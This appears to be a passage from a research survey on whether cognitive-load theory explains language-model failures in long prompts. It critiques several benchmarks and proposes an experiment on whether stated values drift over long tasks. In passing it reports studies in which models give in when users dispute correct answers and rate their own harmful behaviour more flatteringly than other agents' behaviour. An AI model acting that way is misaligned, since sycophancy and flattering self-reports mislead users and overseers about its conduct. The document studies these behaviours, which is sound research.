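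A load account is most plausible for the decline that remained after Gong weakened the competing letters. Interference could still explain that decline, since the letters kept half of their identity, or it may be harder for models to single out a position further back. Storage is an unlikely cause, since the context holds the same number of letters in 2-back and 4-back. To attribute the decline to load, one would have to identify a resource that 4-back uses more of than 2-back does, and show that an unrelated task uses it too.

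## Do different kinds of load draw on one common limit?

The load account mainly predicts that two different kinds of demand will do more harm together than expected from their separate effects. There is little evidence on this so far. Wang and Sun claim that there is a single capacity, but Chattaraj and Raj's results give this little support. Two benchmarks based on cognitive load theory come closer to testing the prediction directly.

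### Puzzles with adjustable load

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) uses logic puzzles whose difficulty, length and share of distractors can each be set separately. Each puzzle describes a few people and then lists updates that apply in order. Suppose Brent is wearing green socks and purple gloves, and last listened to classical music. In the first update, everyone in green socks listens to electronic music. In the second, everyone in purple gloves who last listened to classical music changes to yellow gloves. Brent's gloves stay purple, because he last listened to electronic music. At the end, the model has to give one fact about one person.

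The difficulty setting controls how many people there are, how many attributes each person has, and how many conditions an update can contain. Length ranges from 20 to 250 updates. Distractors are updates that change only people the question doesn't ask about. Kaiser and colleagues treat difficulty as intrinsic load, distractors as extraneous load, and length as a rough stand-in for germane load. They tested 22 models on 140 combinations of these settings.

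Increasing puzzle length reduced accuracy the most. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason fell from 89% correct with 20 updates to 48% with 100. At 250 updates, only OpenAI's GPT-5 (76%) and o3 (68%) scored above 50%. But part of this decline comes from the test's limit of 32,000 tokens for input and output combined. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that limit on 268 of its 350 longest puzzles.

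More distractors didn't always make the puzzles harder. Most models did worst when a quarter to a half of the updates were relevant, and better when nearly all of them were distractors. This is probably because each distractor replaces a relevant update. If 95 of 100 updates are distractors, the model has only five changes to follow. Raising the share of distractors therefore increases extraneous load while reducing intrinsic load, so it can't measure the effect of either alone.

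### When do two demands compound?

In a summary for ICLR 2026, Kaiser and colleagues report that in 17 of the 22 models, long, hard puzzles lowered accuracy more than the separate effects of length and difficulty would predict. GPT-5 and o3 showed no detectable interaction, which the researchers consider consistent with handling the two demands almost separately. Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale used for the comparison, which the summary doesn't give.

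Suppose a model gets 95% of short, easy puzzles right, 85% of long, easy ones and 80% of short, hard ones. If length and difficulty each cut accuracy by a fixed proportion, it should get 72% of long, hard ones right (0.85 × 0.80 ÷ 0.95). Many regressions instead add effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The odds are 19 for short, easy puzzles, 5.67 for long, easy ones and 4 for short, hard ones. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the predicted odds for long, hard puzzles are 5.67 × 4 ÷ 19, or 1.19, which is an accuracy of 54%. If the model actually gets 65%, length and difficulty together do more harm than expected under the first method and less than expected under the second.

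The right scale depends on how errors arise. Proportions of correct answers multiply if each demand causes its own errors and any error spoils the answer. The demands' effects on log-odds add if both weaken a single signal that has to stand out from random noise. But a single weakened signal is something like a shared limit, so finding no interaction in log-odds wouldn't show that a model handles the demands separately.

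GPT-5 illustrates the problem. The regression in Kaiser and colleagues' paper uses log-odds and has no term for interactions. With half the updates relevant, its coefficients for GPT-5 imply these accuracies:

| | 20 updates | 250 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest difficulty | 99.97% | 93.0% |
| Highest difficulty | 99.1% | 28.3% |

These figures contain no interaction in log-odds, because the regression doesn't include one. But if the effects multiplied as proportions, the predicted accuracy on the long, hard puzzles would be 92%, not 28%. GPT-5's actual averages also suggest that difficulty matters much more in long puzzles. It solved nearly all the 20-update puzzles, yet its accuracy over all lengths fell from 100% at the lowest difficulty to 82% at the highest. GPT-5 received only 10 puzzles per combination, compared with 100 for most open models, so the test could have missed a modest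 interaction even in log-odds.

The result for the other 17 models may be more robust. When both demands lower accuracy, adding log-odds always predicts a lower score than multiplying proportions. If the researchers used log-odds here too, the two demands compound on both scales in those models.

Even that wouldn't establish a shared capacity, because a longer puzzle has more steps that can go wrong. Suppose a model handles each update correctly 99.9% of the time in easy puzzles and 99.5% of the time in hard ones, and one mistake ruins the answer. With 20 updates, it would solve 98% of the easy puzzles and 90% of the hard ones. With 250 updates, it would solve 78% and 29%. That 29% is lower than the 72% predicted by multiplying proportions and the 40% predicted by adding log-odds, so the demands compound on both scales even though every mistake is independent. In real puzzles, a mistake does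 not always ruin the answer, because a later update can overwrite it. But the most common error in the study was losing track of an update, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

### Changing only the presentation

A better second demand would leave the number of steps in the first task unchanged. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tried several such demands in their benchmark, CogLoadBench, on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They kept each problem and its answer fixed and changed how the prompt presented the problem.

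The problems were of three types. In the maths problems, someone gains and loses objects, and the model has to work out how many are left. In the chains, one substance turns into another over five steps, and the model has to trace the last one back to the first. In the analogies, the model has to work out a rule from examples, such as putting an exclamation mark before a code, and apply it to a new code. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

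| Change to the prompt | Maths | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 49 other problems (19 for analogies) | −14.0 | −14.7 | −37.2 |
| Make the other problems more similar | −8.1 | +4.0 | −31.3 |
| Remember three words | +0.2 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
| Count how often "the" appears | −6.1 | −2.4 | −4.2 |
| Multiply 34 by 26 | −3.2 | −2.9 | −6.4 |
| Shuffle the lines within each problem | −13.2 | −2.5 | −20.7 |
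| Mix lines from different problems | −34.4 | −14.2 | −31.2 |
| Leave part of the problem to be inferred | −7.9 | −36.9 | −11.3 |

Presentation clearly matters. Mixing the lines adds no text, so length isn't the only reason. Chroma found that shuffling a long essay made a hidden sentence easier to find, but that sentence stayed intact, whereas the shuffling here scattered the lines that the model had to combine.

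Different kinds of load don't seem to draw on one common limit. Leaving something to be inferred did by far the most damage in the chains, where a substance's name became "the latter", but much less in maths, where a person's name became "the first person mentioned". More similar distractors badly hurt performance on analogies but slightly improved it on the chains. Gupta and colleagues explain that in the chains the question names a substance that identifies the right chain, while a similar analogy suggests a competing rule. An interference account would also predict this difference.

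The models also differed in which kind of load hurt them most. In maths, Qwen3-14B lost 1.5 points of accuracy when the prompt contained 49 other problems and 11 when it had to count. Llama 3.1 8B lost 30.5 points with the other problems and 3.5 with counting. This is hard to explain with one shared capacity, but five models are too few to be conclusive, and each accuracy has a standard error of 2 to 3.5 points.

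### What did the second task cost?

The three-word task resembles Baddeley and Hitch's digit task. Adding it lowered four models' maths scores by between 1 and 6 points but raised Llama's by 14.5, so the average is poor evidence that models can hold extra information without losing accuracy. Llama also gained 11.5 points when it had to multiply. Extra work shouldn't improve arithmetic, so the added instruction may have changed how Llama approached the problem or formatted its answer.

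The task also barely tests memory, because the three words ("TIGER, RED, JULY") stay in the context and the model can copy them at the end.

Counting and multiplying, which require more work, lowered average accuracy in all three families. This is some evidence of dual-task interference, but Gupta and colleagues scored only the main problem, and a model might have stayed accurate on it by doing the count poorly. They also didn't test a control prompt with a similar extra instruction that required no extra work.

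Multiplying lowered accuracy more on analogies, the hardest family, than on the chains (6.4 percentage points against 2.9), as one would expect if hard problems leave less capacity free. But it lowered the odds of a correct answer less for analogies (23%) than for the chains (52%).

Gupta and colleagues also gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models five passages from legal contracts or five scientific papers. They asked a question about one document, either alone or alongside questions about the others. The documents stayed the same, so this is closer to the comparison needed to test the load account. Adding the other questions lowered the answers' F1 scores, which measure overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100, by 5 to 18 points.

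Asking the models to summarize the other documents instead lowered scores by only 1 to 7 points, less than the extra questions did for every model and both kinds of document. If total work were the problem, summaries should have lowered scores at least as much, since a summary has to cover the document while a question may need only one sentence of it. Several short answers to similar questions may be easier to mix up than summaries. That would be another case of interference, but Gupta and colleagues didn't check for such mix-ups, so it remains a guess.

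### Does the load score measure load?

Accuracy can't show whether shuffled lines and a counting task affect the same thing inside a model, so Gupta and colleagues tried to measure load directly, using a measure they call the Extraneous Load Score. They run the model once over the prompt, before it writes anything, and summarize its activations in 30 numbers. These describe how large the activations are, how concentrated they are, how much they change from layer to layer, and how closely the vectors for the context resemble those for the question. For each model, they train a small neural network on these numbers to distinguish the low-load and high-load versions of a problem.

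They tested the score by Cronbach and Meehl's standards, checking whether it rises with load from presentation and stays flat when only difficulty changes. The table gives the score's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen high-load prompt scores above a randomly chosen low-load one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows how well token count alone separates the two kinds of prompt.

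| Factor | New problems | Factor absent from training | Prompt length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distractors | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Similarity of distractors | 0.924 | 0.579 | 0.488 |
| Second task | 0.999 | 0.458 | 0.787 |
| Mixed lines | 0.998 | 0.754 | 0.500 |
| Something left to infer | 0.705 | 0.470 | 0.487 |
| Mean | 0.925 | 0.650 | 0.652 |

The score works well on new problems with familiar factors. A score trained on two families also transferred to the third, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.81. The researchers see this as a sign that the score measures load in general.

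The score may just be detecting the manipulation. For example, every second-task prompt, in every family, opens with an extra instruction and asks for an extra field in the answer. A classifier could learn to recognize these features without measuring anything the demands have in common. Leaving a whole factor out of training is a better test of this possibility, and the score mostly failed it. The score did well only on the number of distractors, which prompt length alone identifies perfectly, and moderately well on mixed lines. Its mean of 0.65 was no better than that of prompt length.

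Gupta and colleagues accept that no single direction in the activations represents load across all the factors. They emphasize that the score can adapt with little data, since four pairs of examples from the missing factor raised the mean AUC to 0.85. But adapting with so few examples also fits the sceptic's view. For second tasks, four pairs raised the AUC from 0.458 to 0.971, as one would expect if the extra instruction causes an easily detectable change in the activations.

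The score also doesn't track how much accuracy falls. It identified second tasks almost perfectly, although they never lowered accuracy by more than 6.5 points on average. It was weakest on prompts that left something to be inferred, which lowered accuracy by up to 36.9 points. To deal with this, the researchers fitted another version to the accuracy losses. When comparing two kinds of presentation, this version correctly ranked which lowered accuracy more 86.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the original score. But every kind of presentation it had to rank also appeared in its training data, so it could have learned to recognize each one and associate it with a loss.

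The difficulty test has a similar ambiguity. Harder problems lowered accuracy by 16.9 points in maths and 56.6 in analogies, but the score changed by only about 6% of the usual gap between low and high load, rising in maths and falling in analogies. Gupta and colleagues count this as discriminant evidence, and it does show that the score isn't simply a measure of failure. But a score that only detected how problems were presented would behave the same way, because the easy and hard problems had the same format. And if intrinsic and extraneous load draw on one capacity, a measure of how much of it is in use should have risen with difficulty. The score may be a useful warning that a prompt is badly organized, but it doesn't measure a common limit.

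### Turning the load down

Gupta and colleagues then tried to reduce load inside the model. They found a direction in its activations associated with a higher score in the version fitted to losses, and weakened the activations along that direction while the model read the prompt. They tested two Qwen models on contracts and scientific papers under three kinds of load, for 12 settings of 300 prompts each.

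F1 rose by 0.42 points on average across the 12 settings. A random direction changed it by −0.03, and two standard steering methods changed it by 0.05 and −0.17. The researchers give no standard error for the average gain. Their standard errors for the individual settings imply a value of about 0.13 if the errors are independent and about 0.37 if they are perfectly correlated. The settings share models and documents, so their errors may be correlated. The average gain is therefore between about one and three standard errors above zero. Only one setting had a gain more than two standard errors above zero, and two had slightly negative changes.

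Even if the gain is real, it's tiny compared with the losses. With 49 distractor passages in the prompt, Qwen3-32B lost 26.4 points on the contracts, and steering recovered 0.87 points (standard error 0.67). If the direction represented the main cause of the loss, weakening it should have recovered more.

### Measured effects and borrowed vocabulary

Adapala has a more literal theory of overload, in which performance drops sharply once the relevant and irrelevant tokens in a prompt together exceed the model's working memory capacity. The Interleaved Cognitive Evaluation, a benchmark for testing this theory, mixes unrelated passages into questions that require several facts. Three of the five models got every question wrong even without the extra passages, and GPT-4o's answers were often cut off. That leaves Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answered 85% of the questions correctly without extra text,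 82% with neutral filler and 72% when irrelevant passages made up 80% of the prompt.

The filler prompts were as long as the cluttered ones, so the result suggests that the content of the extra text did more harm than its length, although the 95% confidence intervals for 82% and 72% overlap. But the result doesn't fit the formula well. If filler counts as irrelevant text, the formula predicts the same overload for both kinds of prompt. Accuracy also fell gradually, from 82% to 78% to 72%, as the share of irrelevant text rose. Adapala never estimates the capacity, so no result could show that a model had exceeded it.

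Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, use load theory to design a team of models. Several agents work on a problem with different styles of thinking, share a running summary instead of rereading everyone's messages, and pass their work to a final agent that combines it. The team helped mainly on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, while on simpler instruction-following the overhead of coordination outweighed the benefit. Shang and colleagues say that load theory predicts this pattern, but we would also expect it without load theory, because several attempts help most when one attempt often fails.

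Shang and colleagues' evidence for load inside a single model is indirect. As arithmetic problems got harder, the model's attention spread over more tokens, and its entropy rose from 4.44 to 5.04. More detailed instructions made the correct answers to hard tasks less surprising to the model but made little difference on easy tasks. Both results may have other explanations, since harder problems may require attention to more of the numbers, and good instructions contain hints about the answer. Shang and colleagues call the link to working memory a functional analogy that guides their design, and don't claim that the mechanism is the same. The analogy seems a reasonable way to generate designs, but a successful design doesn't show that the agents had a shared capacity for it to relieve.

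### Two demands at once

Gupta and colleagues varied one factor at a time, so their results can't show whether two factors compound, but their materials could be used to test this. In maths, the models got about 89% right with ordinary prompts, 82% when they also had to count, and 55% when the prompt mixed lines from different problems. Counting adds no steps to the maths problem itself, unlike the extra updates in the logic puzzles.

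For prompts with both demands, multiplying proportions predicts 51% accuracy and adding log-odds predicts 41%. An accuracy near 51% would not be evidence of a shared limit. A result between the two predictions would be ambiguous, and an accuracy clearly below 41% would mean the demands compound on both scales. The experimenters would also have to score the count, add a control prompt that tells the model to ignore the counting instruction, and find the same result with other pairs of demands.

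## What does each account predict when a model is asked about its values during a long task?

A model might condemn comforting lies in a new chat but excuse them after 50,000 tokens of fixing software. It is harder to say whether its values have changed than whether its answer has.

### What does the answer measure?

Asking a model how it would behave is a poor way to find out. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how nine models behaved in nine evaluations, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. One evaluation measures how often a model gives in when a user disputes a correct exam answer. The researchers then asked each model to predict its own rate for each exam subject, and Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for all of them.

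Across the nine evaluations, the models' predictions correlated at only 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did at least as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe AI assistants in general, probably from what they learned in training. Models did give more flattering answers about themselves, putting their own rate of harmful behaviour about 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of AI agents in general.

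The study cites other work in which stated values do predict behaviour in particular settings, so it doesn't show that they never matter. It also tested predictions of behaviour, so it applies more directly to "Would you lie to a user?" than to "Is it wrong to lie to a user?" It does mean that a model's self-description can drift during a long task while its behaviour stays the same, or the reverse.

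An experimenter can allow for this in two ways. The first is to ask the model the same question about capable AI assistants in general. If both answers move by the same amount, the task has changed how the model describes assistants, and there is no reason to think it has changed anything specific to the model. The second is to test the behaviour directly, for example by having a user ask hopefully whether their failed project was any good.

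### Trained-in and prompt-given values

To compare a value from training (trained-in) fairly with one stated in the prompt (prompt-given), an experimenter needs the same value in both forms.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a character into a model. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, such as a sarcastic one and one that puts human flourishing first. A larger model answered questions with these statements in its prompt, and a small model answered the same questions without them. The researchers trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers, then trained it further on 12,000 of its own reflections and conversations with itself. An experimenter could use this method to train a character into one copy of a model and put the same character's statements in another copy's prompt.

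Maiya and colleagues report that trained characters withstood adversarial prompts better than characters set by a prompt. The adversarial prompts were designed to make the model drop its role, so the result may not apply to a long, uneventful repair log.

The value should also differ from what the original model would say. If the prompt tells an honest model to be honest, the model can lose track of the instruction without any change in its answers. A value such as "a kind answer matters more than an accurate one" would be a better choice, because a model that loses track of it should drift back toward the original model's view.

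### Moral judgement under load in people

The idea that load might change a model's values has a precedent in psychology. In *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2008) gave people dilemmas in which they could save several lives by harming someone. In one, a parent hiding from enemy soldiers with other villagers must decide whether to smother a crying baby whose noise would give them all away. Greene and colleagues theorised that approving of such harm for the sake of the better outcome (a utilitarian judgement) takes deliberate thought, while rejecting it is an automatic emotional response. Load should therefore interfere only with the utilitarian judgement.

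The 82 participants read the dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen, and in the load condition they had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (Zheng, Wang and Tian, 2025) reports that load slowed utilitarian judgements by about three-quarters of a second and did not significantly change the speed of the others. But under load, people were just as likely to approve of smothering the baby. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* suggests that the digits may have interfered with counting lives rather than with moral thinking, and that watching for letters or faces would be a better test.

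Later results conflict. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) lists two studies, of 311 and 85 people, that did not reproduce the slowing, and two, of 57 and 191 people, in which load changed the judgements themselves. The study of 311 people, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, also found no significant effect on judgements. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite of what the theory predicts. Students who had to remember a complicated dot pattern were more willing to sacrifice one person for five, but only when they would have to act themselves.

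The best summary is *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024), which combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies used load, while others used time pressure, fatigue or instructions to think carefully. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the predicted direction. This was not quite statistically significant, and it disappeared after a correction for unpublished studies. The load studies alone showed no reliable effect.

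The human evidence gives little reason to expect that load changes moral views. The original finding was about speed, and a transformer can slow down only by writing more before it answers. Rehren also left out studies in which people made judgements about themselves, so this evidence doesn't cover how people describe themselves under load.

### The predictions

The table's predictions for models are all derived from each account's mechanism, because the published versions deal with recall and reasoning and don't mention value probes. A value question usually has no right answer, so an answer counts as harmed only if it moves away from the model's own baseline or becomes less consistent.

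| Account | Which value answers change? | Does finishing the task help? | Do factual answers get worse? | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Trained-in and prompt-given | Yes, even though its text remains | Yes | A harder open task does more harm at the same length |
| Dilution | Prompt-given | No | Only if the answer is in the context | Competing text does more harm than neutral filler |
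| Retrieval failure | Prompt-given | No | Only if the answer is in the context | Restating the value repairs the answer |
| Training length | Mostly prompt-given | No | Yes, mostly if the answer is far back in the context | Neutral filler does as much harm as other text, from a distance that depends on training |
| Conditioning on content | Both, in a direction set by the text | No | No | A short text may be enough, and opposite texts have opposite effects |

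Some of these predictions are less certain than they look, because a model may express a trained-in value partly in response to an opening prompt line such as "You are a helpful assistant". If the model attends less to that line as the task goes on, the trained-in value might weaken too.

Unfamiliar context lengths may also affect answers a model learned in training. Llama-3.1-8B did worse on exam questions that came after thousands of spaces, so an experimenter shouldn't assume that long contexts leave such answers unchanged.

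The load account predicts that answers recover once the task is finished, which is the riskiest of the predictions. The context is still as long at that point and contains the same text, so none of the other accounts gives a clear reason to expect this recovery.

### An experiment to separate them

Suppose the value is "a kind answer matters more than an accurate one", and the probe asks, "How wrong is it to tell a user a comforting lie, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely)?" The experiment varies four things:

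- **Length:** the context has 2,000 or 50,000 tokens.
- **Text:** it consists of random words, an ordinary software repair log, or the same log with some messages replaced by ones that contradict the value, such as a customer's complaint that false reassurance cost him a week.
- **Task:** it is open or finished when the probe arrives.
- **Value:** it is trained-in or prompt-given.

This makes 24 combinations, or cells. The random words serve as neutral filler.

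Every conversation includes a short problem, so that the task can vary while the rest of the text stays the same. The problem might be to work out the final time limit from a list of eight changes to a settings file, applied in order. In the finished version, the model gives the time limit just before the probe. In the open version, it must give the time limit right after answering the probe, and a line of similar length replaces the earlier answer.

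*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) offers a partial template for this. It had models count a sequence while they had a separate problem to solve, compared the result with a control of the same length, and graded both answers, which Gupta and colleagues did not. But the models answered the separate problem before giving the count, so they may have finished with that problem by the time they gave the count. Asking for the probe's answer first avoids this.

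Even so, an open task may not put any demand on a model. A person has to keep a time limit in mind, but a model can ignore the settings file while it answers the probe and reread it afterwards. The experimenter should therefore make the problem harder until leaving it open lowers accuracy on unrelated arithmetic. If no version lowers it, the experiment hasn't created any load, and stable value answers wouldn't be evidence for or against the load account. The factual control has to be a different task from the arithmetic, because the experimenter would have chosen the problem for its effect on arithmetic accuracy.

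The factual control questions should come in two kinds to match the values. Some should have answers that are in the weights, such as the chemical symbol for iron. Others should have answers that appear only at the start of the prompt, next to the value statement, such as the name of the project's manager. If a model gets the manager's name wrong as often as it departs from the prompt-given value, the problem probably isn't specific to values.

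Finally, each probe needs its own copy of the conversation, because a model that answers several in a row may keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by copying a real coding session at a chosen point, asking one question in the copy and then discarding the copy, so the original session never contains a probe.

Two features of their design make it a poor test of load, though it wasn't meant as one. They tell the model to "set the coding task aside" before each question, so the task is arguably no longer open. Their control is meaningless filler with the same length and pattern of turns but no task, so a difference between the session and the filler could come from the content of the session or from the work it involves.

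### Is it a shift or more scatter?

If a model's average answer changes, it may have moved toward a different view or just become less consistent. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) makes a similar point about people. If half of a group would sacrifice one person to save five, researchers tend to conclude that half reasoned about consequences and half about duties. But people answering at random would also split evenly, as would people who all reasoned the same way and made many mistakes.

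The results below are invented. They show how 100 copies of the model with the trained-in value might answer in a baseline cell and in two others.

| Cell (invented results) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean | Standard deviation | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: short, random words, task finished | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 96% |
| Long, random words, task open | 22 | 40 | 22 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.51 | 81% |
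| Long, contradicting text, task finished | 5 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.56 | 0.74 | 95% |

The average rises by 0.56 in both cells, so averages alone would not distinguish them. In the open-task cell, the rise comes from scatter. The answers are distributed as if 72 copies answered as usual and 28 picked a number at random. Random answers average 4, so they pull a low average up even though no copy has become more opposed to comforting lies. The median is still 2, and factual accuracy has dropped. The load account would predict this pattern, provided that both the scatter and the factual errors disappear in the matching cell with the task finished.

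In the cell with contradicting text, nearly the whole distribution of answers has moved up, and the median is now 3. The answers are almost as consistent as before, and factual recall is still intact. This pattern fits the account in which the model conditions on the content of the text.

Real data will rarely be this clean, so it would help to add logs with the opposite content, in which customers are grateful for a kind lie. If content causes the change, these logs should lower the average, while random answering should raise it toward 4 whatever the customers say. A question with a baseline near 4 would be even better, because the average could move in either direction and random answers would barely change it.

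The experimenter also needs many different logs, with many copies of the model run on each. Suppose one log makes every copy harsher and another makes every copy more lenient. The pooled answers would look scattered, even though each log caused a consistent shift. Comparing the spread within each log with the spread between logs would reveal this.

### Which results would leave a tie?

Restating the value just before the probe will probably help, but almost every account can explain why. The new copy is easy to find, attracts attention the old one had lost, is at a familiar distance, and might leave the model with less to keep track of.

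*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) shows how hard such a result is to interpret. Three models received writing tasks with a formatting instruction, such as using only capital letters, and followed it 86–89% of the time. The rate fell to 67–72% when the prompt also contained five maths problems, and rose to 93–100% when the instruction was set apart at the top and a reminder was added at the end. Mittal compares the failures to the way busy people forget something they meant to do.

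But the prompts with the reminder also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do. Some of the failures may also be due to the order of the output rather than forgetting. A model told to end with a certain phrase might put it at the end of the essay, then solve the maths problem and fail the check. With a single maths problem, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with this kind of instruction fell by 50 points, though this is based on only six prompts.

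Two further tests would narrow down why restating a value helps. The first is to ask a separate copy of the conversation to recite the original value. If it recites the value perfectly while other copies give answers that contradict it, the model can find the statement but doesn't use it. The second is to put the extra statement beside the original, 50,000 tokens back. Dilution predicts some improvement, because two matching statements should together receive more attention than one. If distance is the problem, the extra statement should help much less.

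Dilution and retrieval failure would still be hard to tell apart, because attention spread too thinly is one reason a model might fail to find something. Fully separating them requires intervening directly on attention in an open model, as well as looking at its answers. It is easier to separate dilution from training length, by running the experiment on two versions of a model trained on texts of different lengths.

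The load and content accounts could also predict the same result, because an unfinished repair is a kind of content, and a model in the middle of one might answer more like a blunt engineer. If its answers about its values shift while the task is open but its factual accuracy holds up, content is the better explanation. If accuracy falls too, both could be at work. The experimenter could then replace the settings problem with an equally hard one on another subject, such as a seating plan for a wedding. The load account predicts about the same harm from either problem, whereas an effect of content should change with the subject.

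Finally, value answers might stay the same while the open task lowers arithmetic accuracy. This would count against the load account, but a defender could say that training has made the answer about comforting lies so routine that it needs almost no capacity, much as prior knowledge lowers intrinsic load in people. A harder probe could test this reply by describing a patient, what she has asked to know, what her family wants and what the doctor has promised, then asking what the doctor should tell her. If those answers also stay the same while arithmetic accuracy falls, the reply becomes much less plausible.

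## What have measurements of values and self-descriptions in long contexts found?

Some earlier work on this question studied instructions rather than values. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer.

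Over 200 conversations, the copy under test gradually stopped following its own instruction. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. The researchers repeated the test with no instruction for the partner and concluded that the partner's instruction hadn't caused the drift.

Li and colleagues suspected instead that fading attention to the system prompt causes the drift. In one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention spread evenly over all the text, the share would fall with every new token, whether the user or the model wrote it. Li and colleagues say this result shows only that fading attention and drift occur together.

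They then increased the models' attention to the system prompt. If the system prompt's tokens have a total attention weight of $\pi$ in a head, the method raises it to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With a $k$ of 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This tests dilution fairly directly, because it raises attention only on the relevant tokens. Models followed their instructions better but were somewhat less accurate on exam questions. The method worked better than repeating the system prompt in the early rounds, when little attention had faded, but worse in the later ones, so it may strengthen instructions in general rather than repair a loss. The study had no neutral filler, so it can't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of what the partner said.

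### Do characters and values set by a prompt fade?

Later studies used longer conversations and mostly found that models drift back toward their default behaviour. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues told seven models to play fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in half the dialogues and wanted ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe, in the rest. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked test questions there.

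The models played their characters less and less faithfully in both kinds of dialogue, and the decline was larger when the user wanted ordinary help. Each model's answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's profile and toward the answers it gave with no character. The longest dialogues ran from 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, well within each model's context window.

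Comparing the two kinds of dialogue shows that content matters, but the effect of length alone remains unknown because neither kind is neutral filler. For example, when the model writes forty recipes in an ordinary assistant's voice, each one adds an example of dropping the character to the context. But answers to questions about the character's background got worse by about the same amount in both kinds of dialogue, as we would expect if length also matters.

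Values given in a prompt seem to fade in the same way. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed models in the first turn to express either strong benevolence or its opposite, and did not repeat the instruction over the next 100 turns. Models drifted toward neutral under both instructions. This study also had no neutral text for comparison.

*Model vs. User* (2026) compares several ways of giving a model a value that it doesn't favour by default. When the value came from a prompt, models tended to return to their default during the conversation, even when the user supported the prompted value. When the researchers instead added a direction to the model's activations, the value mostly held and sometimes grew stronger. Imitation of the user can't explain the return to default when the user supported the prompted value, so a weakening effect of the prompt fits better. But values also shifted in conversations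 where the researchers hadn't steered the assistant. They started strong and settled at a milder level in line with the user's.

Two other studies found less drift, or drift that stops, though neither isolates the effect of length. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated societies of people with assigned values, and under its strict measure only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4% of those played by the small model Gemma-4-E4B changed their position. But the baseline was each character's first two conversations, so the measure misses any change within them. *Drift No More?* (2025) studied drift from a user's goals and instructions and found that it levels off. Its dialogues lasted only eight to ten turns, according to Ding and colleagues, so they are weak evidence about long tasks.

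### Recalling a rule without following it

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (October 2026) tried to distinguish retrieval failure from readout failure in models that stop following an instruction. Each dialogue opens with a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and continues with related questions that don't mention it. At turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12, the model gets the next request in one copy of the dialogue and is asked to list its active instructions in another. Seven models produced 875 scored answers.

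In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the other copy could state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84.4% without that model. The average score fell only slightly with depth, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12.

The scoring weakens this evidence for a readout failure. An answer passed only if it both followed the rule and handled the request properly, so some of the 79 failures may have followed the rule. Zhu and Yuan checked this on 70 further answers. Thirty failed the combined test, but only 13 broke the rule. The other copy could state the rule in only 3 of those 13 cases, largely because Gemini never did and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only once in ten attempts. In at least one case Claude followed the rule but refused to say what it was, so failing to state a rule doesn't always mean the model has forgotten it. The main figures also have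 problems. GPT-5.4-mini scores 98.4% overall, but its scores on the five types of rule average 89%.

The twelve-turn dialogues were also short, at about 1,800 tokens with GPT-5.4. In a smaller 50-turn test, GPT-5.4 fell from 96% to 82.5% and Gemini from 54% to 32.5%, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 100% to 95%. Zhu and Yuan wrote the later questions to make the rule harder to follow, for instance by inviting long answers, and they used no neutral filler. The decline could therefore come from length, from the harder questions, or from both.

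Their clearest case of models knowing a rule but not applying it comes from another test, which left out Gemini. After 50 turns, six models could state every numerical rule but followed these rules only 79.2% of the time. All five failures came from rules that required the model to count something in its own answer, which may be hard for models in a conversation of any length.

### Self-descriptions in real coding sessions

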